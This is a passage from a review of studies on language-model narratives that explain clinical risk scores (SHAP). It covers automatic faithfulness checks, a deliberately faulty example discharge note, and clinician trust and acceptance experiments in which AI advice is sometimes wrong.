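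This kind of connection is often deliberate. Van den Bulck and colleagues reserve the word "narrative" for texts that link features and decisions through cause and effect, and call a plain restatement of the scores a "description". Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues instructed their language models to briefly suggest why each feature might have mattered. Since SHAP values are not causal, a system that follows these conventions must get its causal links from somewhere other than the attributions. A discharge nurse may act on those links the same day, so a description is the safer choice.

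NEURON combines the two methods. Program code writes the sections that list the main features with their values and effects, and a language model writes the paragraph that draws them together. The software also retrieves passages from the patient's notes, a medical terminology and a small library of clinical thresholds, and adds them to the prompt. Retrieval gives the language model information beyond its training, but a clinical threshold serves a different purpose from the baseline used to calculate attributions. NEURON's library puts the danger level for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of poor kidney function, at 43 mg/dL, while the average patient in the study had about 36. A value of 40 might therefore have a positive attribution even though it is below the library's danger level, and the language model would have to reconcile the two.

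### A note for the nurse, and the same note with faults

A nurse-facing note for the example patient could read as follows.

> Her estimated risk of readmission within 30 days is 30%, compared with an average of 12% for all patients. The estimate is above average mainly because she was admitted three times in the past year (+10.5 percentage points). Her twelve medicines (+5.0) and living alone (+2.5) account for the rest of the difference. The model used only these three facts. It has no information on why she was admitted, how she manages her medicines or whether anyone visits her. The points explain the estimate and do not predict what a change in her care would achieve.

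The next version reads just as smoothly, and the letters mark its faults.

> Her risk of readmission is 30%, well above the average of 12%. The main reason is her long medication list (a). She takes fourteen medicines (b), which make her dizzy and confused (c). Her three admissions in the past year add to the risk, while living alone lowers it slightly (d). Stopping the medicines would cut her risk to 25% (e). She should go to a nursing facility rather than home (f).

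| Mark | Fault | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a | Wrong rank | Her admissions have the largest attribution, 10.5 points against 5.0 for the medicines |
| b | Wrong value | The record lists twelve medicines |
| c | Invented reason | Neither the record nor the model contains anything about dizziness or confusion |
| d | Wrong sign | The attribution for living alone is +2.5 |
| e | Causal claim | The attribution does not estimate the effect of stopping medicines |
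| f | Unsupported advice | The model predicts readmission and does not compare places of care |

A nurse with the chart open can spot the wrong number of medicines in seconds. The claim about dizziness is harder to catch, because many patients on long medication lists are dizzy and a nurse may assume a colleague recorded it. Some unsupported advice is still reasonable, as a medication review would be for this patient. But the grounds for the review are clinical, so the note should suggest it separately and name the guideline or person it comes from.

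The good note is also worded as a statement about the model, as in "The estimate is above average because she was admitted three times." The same attribution written as "Her admissions raise her risk" sounds like a statement about the patient's health.

### The first automatic tests

Researchers began to measure such faults on a larger scale in 2024. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o, a leading language model at the time, both to write the texts and to grade them. The data covered house prices, school results, poisonous mushrooms and malicious PDF files. They combined 169 explanations with each of 13 versions of the prompt to produce 2,197 texts, at about 0.4 US cents each, including grading.

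The researchers graded each text on accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, scaling each grade to a maximum of 4. Accuracy meant that everything in the text agreed with the SHAP explanation, and completeness meant that the text included every feature with its value and direction. Fluency meant similarity to sample texts written by hand, and conciseness depended on the word count.

With instructions alone, the texts scored 4.0 for accuracy and completeness but only 0.85 for conciseness. With one hand-written sample added to the prompt, conciseness rose to 3.75 and accuracy fell to 3.29, equivalent to about 82% of texts being accurate. With five samples, accuracy fell to 3.11. The best overall result came from one hand-written sample and three generated ones that had already passed the grader, with accuracy back up to 3.80, or about 95%. A hospital that wants notes in its own style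 would face the same trade-off and would also need to check its sample notes.

These percentages depend on the grader. Zytek and colleagues checked it against human labels on 50 texts for accuracy and another 50 for completeness, and it agreed with the human label in 96% of cases on each. However, they had adjusted the grader's instructions until it did well on those same texts, so it may agree with humans less often on new ones.

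The grader did poorly on two of the nine sets of sample texts. One set, about PDF files, used phrases such as "the larger file size". The grader had no averages to compare with and apparently treated these phrases as errors, and texts in this style scored 0 for accuracy. In the other set, GPT-4o wrote that broad gills and the absence of a smell made a mushroom more likely to be poisonous. The sentence was faithful because both attributions were positive, but the grader marked it as inaccurate. Zytek and colleagues speculate that safety training made GPT-4o cautious about mushrooms.

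Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues used a language model more narrowly, to extract each feature's rank, sign and value from the finished text. A simple program then compared these with the SHAP table. Each accuracy score is the share of extracted items that match, and values that the text leaves out do not count.

By this method, the faulty note above has a rank accuracy of one third, because it swaps the admissions and the medicines and so ranks both wrongly. Its sign accuracy is two thirds, because only living alone has the wrong sign, and its value accuracy is also two thirds. The dizziness, the claim about stopping medicines and the advice on the nursing facility do not affect any of the three scores, so the note would score 100% with these faults left in if faults a, b and d were corrected.

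To test the extraction step, the researchers shuffled the attributions of 60 explanations before the texts were written, and the method flagged all 60 texts. It also flagged 8 of 60 texts that team members had written by hand. Seven of the eight contained a mistake or an ambiguous phrase, and the other was a false alarm.

In the main comparison, four language models each explained 60 predictions about football awards, credit and school results. The researchers repeated the whole process four times.

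| Writer | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90–98% | 98–99% | 96–99% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88–91% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 84–87% | 98–100% | 98–99% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82–83% | 96% | 99–100% |
| Researchers | 94–97% | 97–98% | 93–95% |

The language models copied numbers more reliably than the researchers did, and most of the models also made fewer sign errors. But the error rates are per feature, and each text covered four features. If 1.5% of signs are wrong, up to 6% of texts contain a wrong sign. On a ward with twenty discharges a day, that could mean one such text a day. Every model did worse when given the same data with a much shorter prompt, and one model's sign accuracy fell to 77%.

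### When the attribution is surprising

The most important result came from a test in which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order and all the signs in the SHAP tables before giving them to the language models. If the models had copied the reversed signs faithfully, almost none of the signs in their text would have matched the original table, but between 15% and 31% did, depending on the model. For instance, the reversed tables showed that failing earlier courses improved a student's chances, and the models often wrote the opposite. In the school data, this was the feature for which they reversed the sign back at the highest rate.

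Every sign in those tables was wrong, which would not happen in practice. A real table is more likely to hold one strange attribution among several sensible ones, and we do not know how often a language model would change that one. The risk is still serious, because people most need to see the strange attributions. In the pneumonia study described earlier, doctors found a dangerous pattern because a readable rule stated that asthma lowered the risk of death. If a language model had "corrected" the sign, the text would have made medical sense and the doctors would have had no reason to look further.

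The mushroom example shows that a grader can fail in the same way. If one language model replaces a strange reason with a plausible one, a second that judges partly by plausibility may approve the false text and reject a true one. Using a program to compare the extracted signs with the table avoids this at the final step, although a language model still extracts the signs.

The researchers also tried to detect unreasonable explanations by their perplexity, which measures how low a probability a language model assigns to the wording. This worked on isolated sentences they had altered by hand, but not consistently on the texts written from reversed tables, probably because the language models had generated plausible-sounding reasons for the false claims.

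### Newer models and automatic revision

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) later moved the check into the writing process. One language model writes a text, and another extracts the ranks, signs and values from it. A program then lists the mismatches. In some versions, a further step explains how to correct them. The first model revises the text, and the cycle repeats until no mismatches remain or it reaches the maximum number of rounds. The paper tests five versions of this system on five datasets, using GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other language models.

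The best result came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simplest version, where three rounds reduced the number of unfaithful texts by 90%. If 20 texts in 100 had a fault at the start, two would still have one at the end. For four of the five language models, a majority vote among several copies improved the results further. One example, about a student, contains three of the faults in the nurse's note. It gives 5 instead of 4 for how often the student goes out, reverses the effect of weekend drinking and swaps the ranks of two features.

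A text that passes this check is labelled "100% faithful to the SHAP table". The label is correct, but it is easy to read too much into it. The program compares the rank, sign and value of four features, and an optional step looks for awkward transitions and contradictions, so a causal claim or an invented symptom can pass both. A hospital could reduce that risk by forbidding such statements in the prompt and having a second program reject any text with words like "should" or "would reduce", though this would also reject some harmless texts.

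Explanations written by newer language models still need checking. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five models, from the small Ministral 14B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 people from each of four datasets, all of whom had received an unfavourable prediction about credit, work or education. They found that particular feature values triggered plausible but false statements. Because some values are more common in one social group than in another, some groups received more of these errors than others. Using a more faithful language model removed this difference.

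The study also varied the personal characteristics, such as sex, age or race, in the language model's prompt. One condition included them, another left them out, and a third gave a false value but changed nothing else. When the prompt disclosed these characteristics, some groups received less explanation or a more negative tone, even though the predictive model had not used them. Leaving them out removed most of that effect. Hospital models usually do use age, and a note may need to mention it, so a hospital cannot simply leave out every such characteristic. It can withhold details that the note does not need and compare notes for patients who differ in only one respect.

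A credit case in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* shows how badly a single text can fail. The generated text correctly places the borrower in the high-risk group, but it lists age, income and the plan to fund a business venture as reasons for high risk, although all three had lowered the score. Of the four claims that could be compared with the attributions, these three have the wrong sign. The text also leaves out the size of the loan, which did raise the score, and recommends close monitoring. All three sign errors agree with the high-risk verdict. One case gives no error rate, but it suggests that in a note for a high-risk patient, the most useful thing to check may be the features that lowered her score.

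### Ninety-nine texts out of a hundred

*Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to discharge work. It used data from 42,464 emergency visits by mental-health patients at an academic medical centre in the American South. About 27% of the visits were followed by a return within 30 days. A language model wrote an explanation for each patient using their SHAP values, their patient data and population statistics. The abstract reports 99% accuracy in translating predictions into clinical explanations.

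The researchers drew 100 explanations at random and checked them against the patient records, the retrieved documents and the population statistics. An explanation passed if its facts were correct, it agreed with medical knowledge, it contained no contradictions and it matched the SHAP values. Two experts also reviewed the explanations independently. Ninety-nine explanations met all four criteria, and the other gave a risk factor as 92 instead of 93.

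This is a good result on a stricter measure than a percentage of features, because a single fault fails a text. With only 100 texts, however, the true failure rate could be as high as about 5%. The four criteria can also conflict. If the model had learned something medically strange, an explanation could hardly match both the SHAP values and medical knowledge. There was almost no such conflict, perhaps because the model's reasons were mostly conventional, such as the number of recent visits.

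The 99% applies to the explanations, not the predictions. The best version of the risk model had an AUC of 0.76 and identified 34% of the visits that led to a return. For the other two thirds, a language model could have accurately explained a score that was too low. Another language model had produced some of the inputs from free text, and it classified patients' home environment correctly only 63% of the time. A note could therefore match the risk model's inputs and still say that a homeless patient lives with family. Ahmed and colleagues did not test whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions.

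In *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026), a language model wrote reports on patients' speech, based on the words that SHAP had marked as signs of cognitive impairment. Two primary care doctors assessed the reports and agreed on 98% of cases, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.85. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 87% of cases by chance, because they gave nearly all the reports the same verdict. The doctors did not see the model's predictions, so they could judge whether a report suited the patient but not whether it explained the model's output.

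### NEURON and the scores that favour prose

Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared NEURON's texts with SHAP results for the heart-failure model. They generated the text 30 times from the same patient's data, attributions and retrieved evidence, so the results show how much the text varies between runs but little about how it would vary between patients. A second language model, which had not written the texts, assigned most of the scores, and no clinicians took part.

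| Score, from 0 to 1 | SHAP written out as text | NEURON's text |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sensemaking | 0.270 | 0.793 |
| Average of the four | 0.558 | 0.807 |

The large difference in sensemaking is partly due to how the score was defined. To score well, an explanation had to pick out the important features, organise them and construct an interpretive narrative. A list of attributions has no narrative, so it was bound to score poorly whether or not a nurse could make sense of it. The difference in faithfulness, the score that does not reward narrative, is less than 0.01.

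NEURON's text also scored 0.942 for coverage of SHAP mass. This is the share of the main attributions' total size, ignoring signs, that belongs to features the text mentions. For the example patient, a note that mentions only her admissions and medicines covers 15.5 of 18 points, or 0.86. The faulty note mentions all three features and scores 1.0, despite its wrong rank, value and sign. High coverage shows that the text left out little, but not that it described the features correctly.

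NEURON's measure of completeness, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted from *Explingo*, is stricter. A feature counts only if the text gives its name, value and direction correctly. The faulty note would score one third, because only the admissions feature meets that standard. NEURON's text scored 0.718, so more than a quarter of the required features lacked a correct name, value or direction. A hospital comparing products should ask for this figure before the 0.942.

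The sample text also interprets the patient's high urea and low urine output as signs of heart and kidney trouble, and recommends closer monitoring of kidney function and stronger support for breathing. This may be medically sound, but the risk model had only estimated the chance of death. The prompt prohibited any mention of SHAP or the model's inner workings, so a reader cannot tell which statements come from the prediction, the patient's notes or the language model's general knowledge. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that the system invented information despite strict rules, and they recommend using the text alongside SHAP, not in place of it.

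### Explanations written without the attributions

A language model can also explain a score without seeing the attributions. In *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave a small Llama model data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care and the predicted risk of death, and asked it to explain the prediction. They compared a single prompt with a sequence of four steps, in which the model interpreted the data, applied clinical guidelines, considered possible explanations and wrote the final text.

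The researchers generated explanations for 38 patients, but only 14 patients had both a usable text and SHAP results. For those 14, they compared the factors named in the text with the three features that had the largest attributions. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. If a text names three factors and one is among the top three features, the index is 1/5, or 0.2.

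| Average over 14 patients | Single prompt | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the top three SHAP features | 0.171 | 0.077 |
| Agreement with the predicted level of risk | 93% | 79% |
| Use of clinical guidelines | 0.143 | 0.762 |
| Plausibility | 0.671 | 0.700 |

With a single prompt, half the texts shared no factor with SHAP's top three. They were still moderately plausible, and they nearly always pointed to the right level of risk because the prompt contained the predicted risk. The four-step version used guidelines far more and overlapped with SHAP even less. With 14 patients, the fall in overlap could be chance, and the difference in agreement amounts to two patients. The increase in the use of guidelines is large enough that chance is a less likely explanation.

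*Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), a financial study, gives a likely reason for the poor overlap. It had language models make predictions and compared their SHAP values with those of LightGBM, the tree-based method mentioned earlier. The two sets agreed on the direction of a feature's effect only 50 to 60% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The study suggests that the language models' explanations of their own predictions reflect associations with feature names more than patterns in the data. If so, a language model given only a patient's record and a risk of 30% will explain why such a patient might be at risk in general. A nurse could find that useful as a clinical summary, but it should not be labelled "reasons for this score".

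Small models like the one Zhu and colleagues used appeal to hospitals because they can run on local computers. However, fluent writing is a less reliable sign of accuracy in small models than in larger ones. When Zytek and colleagues gave their prompt to a model with 7 billion parameters, it scored 3.91 out of 4 for fluency and 0.98 for accuracy. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also found that a small model frequently invented information, while a larger one did so less often.

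### What a perfect match leaves open

All the automatic checks rely on the assumption that the SHAP table is correct. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state this assumption, as do He and Martens. In the earlier example, the patient's recent operation had an attribution of zero. The sentence "Her estimate is above average because she lives alone" would have the right rank and sign and cover all of the SHAP mass. But it would misdescribe the model, which does not use living situation for patients who have had a recent operation.

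Comparing the text with the attributions also can't show that a score is wrong because data are missing, such as the unrecorded admissions to another hospital in the earlier example. Asking the patient or her family could reveal the missing data, which is one reason for the note to list the facts the model used.

An accurate sentence can still mislead readers. "Her twelve medicines add 5 percentage points" agrees exactly with the attribution, but many readers would conclude that the model would give her 25% without information about her medicines, when the figure is 22%. Zytek and colleagues planned a grade for texts that were accurate but misleading. They dropped it because neither people nor the language model could apply it consistently, and their accuracy score is now either 0 or 1.

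## Studies of whether clinicians accept and like the explanations

A note that matches the model's attributions can't help a patient if the nurse ignores it, so acceptance studies test how clinicians respond to explanations. Researchers show clinicians a prediction, with or without an explanation, and record whether they change their answer, how much they trust the system and whether they would like to use it. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) covers 31 studies of people using explanations in clinical decision support. More than 80% used methods that, like SHAP, explain a trained model from the outside, and the typical study had a small group of clinicians. Few participants in such studies have been nurses.

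### Weight of advice

Researchers usually measure acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice after seeing it, as a fraction of the distance between the two.

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a nurse estimates a patient's readmission risk at 20%, sees that the model's estimate is 30%, and then revises their own estimate to 25%. The weight of advice is (25 − 20) / (30 − 20) = 0.5. A nurse who stays at 20% scores 0, and one who adopts the model's 30% scores 1.

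The formula can't be used when a nurse's first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero, so researchers have to drop the case. When the advice is 30%, a nurse who moves from 29% to 30% scores a full 1, even though she changed her answer by only one point. A nurse who moves away from the advice gets a negative score, which some researchers set to zero. Others ignore the sign, so moving away from the advice counts as accepting it.

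A bigger limitation is that the formula doesn't include the correct answer. For the patient whose record lacks two admissions to another hospital, the nurse has heard about them and first estimates the risk at 30%. The model estimates 10%, and she lowers her estimate to 15%. Her weight of advice is (15 − 30) / (10 − 30) = 0.75, and she has over-relied on the model. A nurse who moved just as far towards a correct score would also get 0.75.

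### Advice on blood products before surgery

The most detailed comparison of explanation formats is *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about patients in short written cases, saw a decision support system's advice, and decided again. The advice came in three forms, with six cases for each: the result alone, the result with SHAP, and the result with SHAP and a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order to keep practice and fatigue from favouring one form.

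The supplementary tables break the results down by rank and department. Their averages imply the group sizes and the overall figures below.

| Average weight of advice | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 clinicians | about 0.50 | about 0.61 | about 0.73 | |
| Faculty (11) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| Fellows (9) | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.135 |
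| Residents (43) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.004 |
| Medical departments (24) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.001 |
| Surgical departments (20) | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.670 |
| Emergency department (14) | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
| Other departments (5) | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.368 |

Clinicians moved about halfway toward the advice when they saw only the result, and nearly three quarters of the way when they saw the full explanation. Senior doctors changed most. They gave the bare result less weight than any other group did, but followed the advice as closely as residents did when they saw the clinical explanation. Experienced doctors may want a reason before they change their minds, but this pattern comes from eleven people.

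In the surgical departments, SHAP raised acceptance by only 0.02 and the clinical explanation by another 0.08, and the differences were not statistically significant. With 20 people in this group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. But the surgical staff liked the explanations about as much as everyone else did. Their usability rating rose from 57.9 to 69.1, and their trust and satisfaction scores also rose significantly. Trust, satisfaction and usability were correlated with acceptance across the whole sample, but the surgical group shows that clinicians can like an explanation and still hardly act on it.

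Across all 63 clinicians, usability on a standard 0-to-100 scale rose from 60.3 with the result alone to 68.5 with SHAP and 72.7 with the clinical explanation. The total trust score rose from about 25.8 to 28.9 and 31.0. Satisfaction rose more steeply, from about 18.6 to 27.0 and 31.9, but the questionnaire measures satisfaction with the explanation, and the result-only version had none.

On separate usability questions scored from 1 to 5, clinicians' ratings rose from 3.0 to 4.1 for wanting to use the system often and from 2.8 to 3.5 for confidence in using it. Clinicians also saw less inconsistency in the system. Their ratings of its complexity barely changed, despite the extra material.

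The abstract and the supplementary tables report how far the clinicians moved toward the advice but not whether any of it was wrong, so the weight of 0.73 does not distinguish appropriate reliance from over-reliance. If all the advice was right, the explanations brought decisions closer to the correct answer, but the study could not show what the same doctors would have done with bad advice. If some of it was wrong, part of the increase was over-reliance.

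The comparison also doesn't show what made the third version persuasive, because that version added both words and medical content to the chart. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the two in experiments with members of the public and medical students, comparing SHAP with Occlusion-1, which hides one feature at a time and reports how much the prediction changes. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 more. But when the researchers controlled for format, the only remaining difference was between Occlusion-1 as text and SHAP as a chart, which suggests that people mostly preferred text. A hospital that replaces a SHAP chart with a narrative may therefore see acceptance rise even if the narrative contains nothing new.

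### Changing an answer and reporting trust

In *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) recruited healthcare workers online and analysed the answers of 28, of whom 20 were nurses and five were doctors. Each participant read the histories of two patients and estimated the chance that each patient would soon have a heart attack. They then saw the AI's prediction for both patients. For one of the two, they also saw which past diagnoses had influenced the prediction, marked in colour and summarised in writing.

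Without the explanation, the median weight of advice was 0, so at least half the participants did not change their estimates. With it, the median was 0.31. The AI gave a plain yes in both cases, which the researchers counted as advice of 100%. At that weight, a nurse who started at 60% would have moved to about 72%. Full acceptance is a strange target under this scoring, since a careful forecaster would seldom call a heart attack certain. The formula also ignored the direction of movement. Because the researchers chose only patients for whom the AI was right, the experiment could not detect over-reliance, as they acknowledge.

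Participants' stated trust, intention to use the system and gain in confidence after the advice were no higher with the explanation. Many found the explanation unsatisfying. One doctor complained that it made the decision longer and more arduous, and some participants asked for a version in natural language. Participants moved towards the advice despite these opinions, and Panigutti and colleagues suggest that this may be a form of automation bias.

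One nurse said doctors in her acute medical department were keen to send patients home, and she thought such a tool could help nurses justify keeping a patient in. Nurses can thus use an explanation to support their case when they disagree with a colleague. This is useful if the score is right, but a nurse could cite a wrong score just as confidently.

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 doctors in Vienna estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients before and after seeing a computed probability. The doctors believed they were using two AI systems, one of which came with explanations. Both actually showed the same predefined probabilities, and the explanation was a graphic of real and fictional factors with randomly generated values.

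The median weight of advice was 0.35 without the graphic and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. In 30% of cases the doctors kept their original answer, and in the rest they typically moved about halfway toward the advice. Months later, the researchers asked them how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median of 7 out of 10 to the system with the explanatory graphic and 4 to the one without, although the graphic's contents were random.

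The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish why only one changed behaviour. Together they show that a hospital cannot infer from a trust questionnaire whether an explanation will change clinicians' decisions, or infer clinicians' trust from changes in their decisions.

### What heart specialists preferred

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany about a prototype that warns when a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. The model used seven laboratory values. All fifteen clinicians saw three explanations of the same prediction for the same patient.

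The fifteen participants ranked three kinds of explanation. The first was a SHAP bar chart. The second was a table of counterfactuals, small changes to the inputs that would change the model's prediction, such as a lower value of NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain. The third was an anchor, a rule that two laboratory values were enough to put the patient in the high-risk band. Twelve participants ranked the SHAP chart first, and ten ranked the anchor last because it added little to what they already knew.

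Despite the favourable ratings, some participants misunderstood the explanations. Seven were unsure what SHAP values meant until someone explained them. Six read the three rows of the counterfactual table as one patient's values over time, when each row was a separate hypothetical case. The interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation beforehand, so a nurse who sees one on a busy ward without that introduction might do worse.

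The clinicians immediately saw how someone could mistake the counterfactuals for treatment advice. One cardiologist feared that a colleague might order a transfusion because the table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin. Another of the suggested changes would have been "incompatible with life". A heart failure nurse pointed out that nobody can raise haemoglobin on demand.

The clinicians were less wary of SHAP. Among the favourable comments, Haas and colleagues quote a cardiologist who would take the chart into account when choosing doses and investigating anaemia. Looking for anaemia in such a patient may be good medicine, but SHAP gives no guidance on doses. Clinicians found the SHAP chart easiest to read, and they may also act on it most quickly without checking what it means.

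Ten participants said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own experience. One of them had expected NT-proBNP to matter most, and it did. This agreement is evidence only that the example was plausible, which two senior cardiologists had already checked before the interviews. No participant saw a surprising attribution like the one for asthma, so the study could not show whether the chart would help anyone notice a fault in the model.

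The interviews were more useful as a test of the design. Participants wanted normal ranges beside the patient's values, and one found a change in risk more informative than a single percentage. Eight wanted a combination of explanations, such as the SHAP chart by default, with counterfactuals available with a click for doubtful cases. One cardiologist thought the short rule would suit a discharge letter. Haas and colleagues also warn that persuasive explanations of wrong predictions may lead to over-reliance.

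Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, tested a system that detects abnormal heart rhythms and uses a language model to turn the SHAP values into a written report. Eleven of twelve practising cardiologists (91.7%) reported more trust in the system. With so few respondents, the share among cardiologists in general could be as low as about 62%, even if these twelve were a random sample. The percentage also does not distinguish trust in correct reports from trust in wrong ones.

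Many papers on risk models now include a small survey of what clinicians think of the explanations. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (2026), five clinicians from one institution gave SHAP explanations average scores between 3.60 and 4.60. The researchers caution against treating these ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

### Mixed effects across studies

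Explanations do not reliably raise clinicians' trust in AI. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the literature up to March 2023 and found ten studies that measured the effect on practising clinicians. Trust increased in five and did not change in three. In the other two, explanations could increase or decrease trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were. The risk of bias was moderate or higher in all ten studies, and the smallest had two participants.

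Only three of the ten used tabular data, the kind that readmission models use. One gave intensive care clinicians SHAP-based explanations in natural language about drug-resistant infections and concluded that their trust had increased, but it did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. In another, doctors and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations because they were long, seemed redundant or delayed the decision. Others looked to the explanations to confirm what they already thought.

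In one of the X-ray studies in the review, doctors without specialist training in radiology made more accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice came with marks on the image, but they were no more confident in their diagnoses. Trust is therefore a poor substitute for measuring performance, since a trust questionnaire would not have detected this improvement.

Newer studies of medical images are more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) counted 33 assessments of trust or confidence, of which 24 found an increase and seven found mixed effects. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance. Some of that improvement may come from the AI's advice rather than the explanation, since at least one of the examples measures the two together. A radiologist can also compare a highlighted area with the image, whereas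 a discharge nurse who reads that three past admissions raised a score has no image to check it against.

### Is acceptance a benefit?

Acceptance studies can be defended on practical grounds, because a correct flag will not lead to a follow-up call if the nurse never reads it or dismisses it. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) describes lack of trust as a key barrier to the adoption of such systems. The heart-attack experiment supports this argument. The AI was right about both patients, but most participants did not change their minds when they saw only its prediction. The explanation at least got some of them to use correct advice. Preference studies are also a cheap way to find a confusing table before a hospital installs the tool.

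Clinicians ask for explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026), a study of acute-care staff that included nurses, 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its output increases trust, while 47% agreed that AI systems are reliable and accurate. Explanations could convince more clinicians that a system is reliable without making it more reliable. Some contributors to the debate in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) argue that clinicians do not need reasons for every recommendation if they have good grounds to think the technology is accurate. On that view, a record of how often the ward's flagged patients returned would help a nurse more than an explanation would. The Danish psychologists interviewed by Kelly and colleagues valued explanations but also wanted continuing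 data on the model's performance.

The objection is that higher acceptance is not a benefit in itself, because its value depends on who is right when the clinician and the model disagree. Suppose they disagree about 100 patients and the model is right about 60. If nurses accept the model's answer half the time, whether or not it is right, they make 50 correct decisions. An explanation that raises acceptance to 70% in all cases increases that to 54, and one that raises it to 70% only where the model is right increases it to 62. If the model is right about only 40 of the 100, raising acceptance to 70% in all cases reduces correct decisions from 50 to 46. Acceptance studies cannot show whether an explanation raises acceptance in all cases or only where the model is right.

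Clinicians' trust in a model may often depend on whether they agree with it rather than on how reliable it is. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's decisions by about 18%. The system also displayed how certain it was, but trust was almost identical for predictions of high and low certainty, at 6.95 and 6.96. Average trust was 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis and 4.8 when they disagreed. A nurse who trusts a score mainly when it matches her own view gains little protection against mistakes that she and the model share.

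A project on Covid-19 patients is closer to discharge work because its model predicted whether a patient needed hospital or could be cared for at home. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer* (2025), ten experienced clinicians compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation. Orlowska, in a thesis on the same project, reports that clinicians followed the model 86% of the time, although it had classified only half of the cases correctly. They must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong predictions, even if they accepted every correct one. These figures do not show that the explanations caused the high compliance, which would require a comparison with the same predictions shown without explanations.

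## Experiments in which the AI is sometimes wrong

The figures from the Covid-19 project don't show how much the explanations contributed to the clinicians' acceptance of wrong advice. To find out, researchers have to show people wrong advice, some of it with an explanation and some without.

### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

Suppose a chart and a short text each raise the share of correct advice that nurses follow from 70% to 85%. The chart also raises the share of wrong advice they follow from 40% to 55%, while the text lowers it to 25%. If all the advice in the experiment is correct, the researchers see 85% in both groups and can't tell which explanation protects patients.

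Researchers also need to know what people would have answered without the AI, because a nurse who would have made the same mistake anyway has not over-relied on the model. Some experiments therefore ask each participant to answer before and after seeing the advice, and others add a group that gets no advice.

If the AI is wrong too often, such as in half the cases, participants may notice and stop listening to it. If it is wrong too rarely, such as in one case out of twenty, most participants see one error or none, and the results are too imprecise to use. In the diagnostic experiments below, the AI gave wrong advice in 17% to 35% of cases.

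### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a news article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI.

The lay people read a short tutorial and then judged whether each of twelve photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two for every participant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four forms of advice. One group saw only the AI's prediction and a confidence figure. Each of the other groups also saw one type of explanation, which was a heat map of the regions that influenced the prediction, three similar images, or a short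 text.

GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, wrote the texts. It received the photograph and the other model's diagnosis, right or wrong, and had to justify that diagnosis. The texts therefore resemble the intensive-care explanations described earlier, which a language model wrote from a prediction without seeing any attributions. The prompt instructed GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which may have made the texts sound more confident.

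The lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change from no AI in percentage points.

| Form of advice | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

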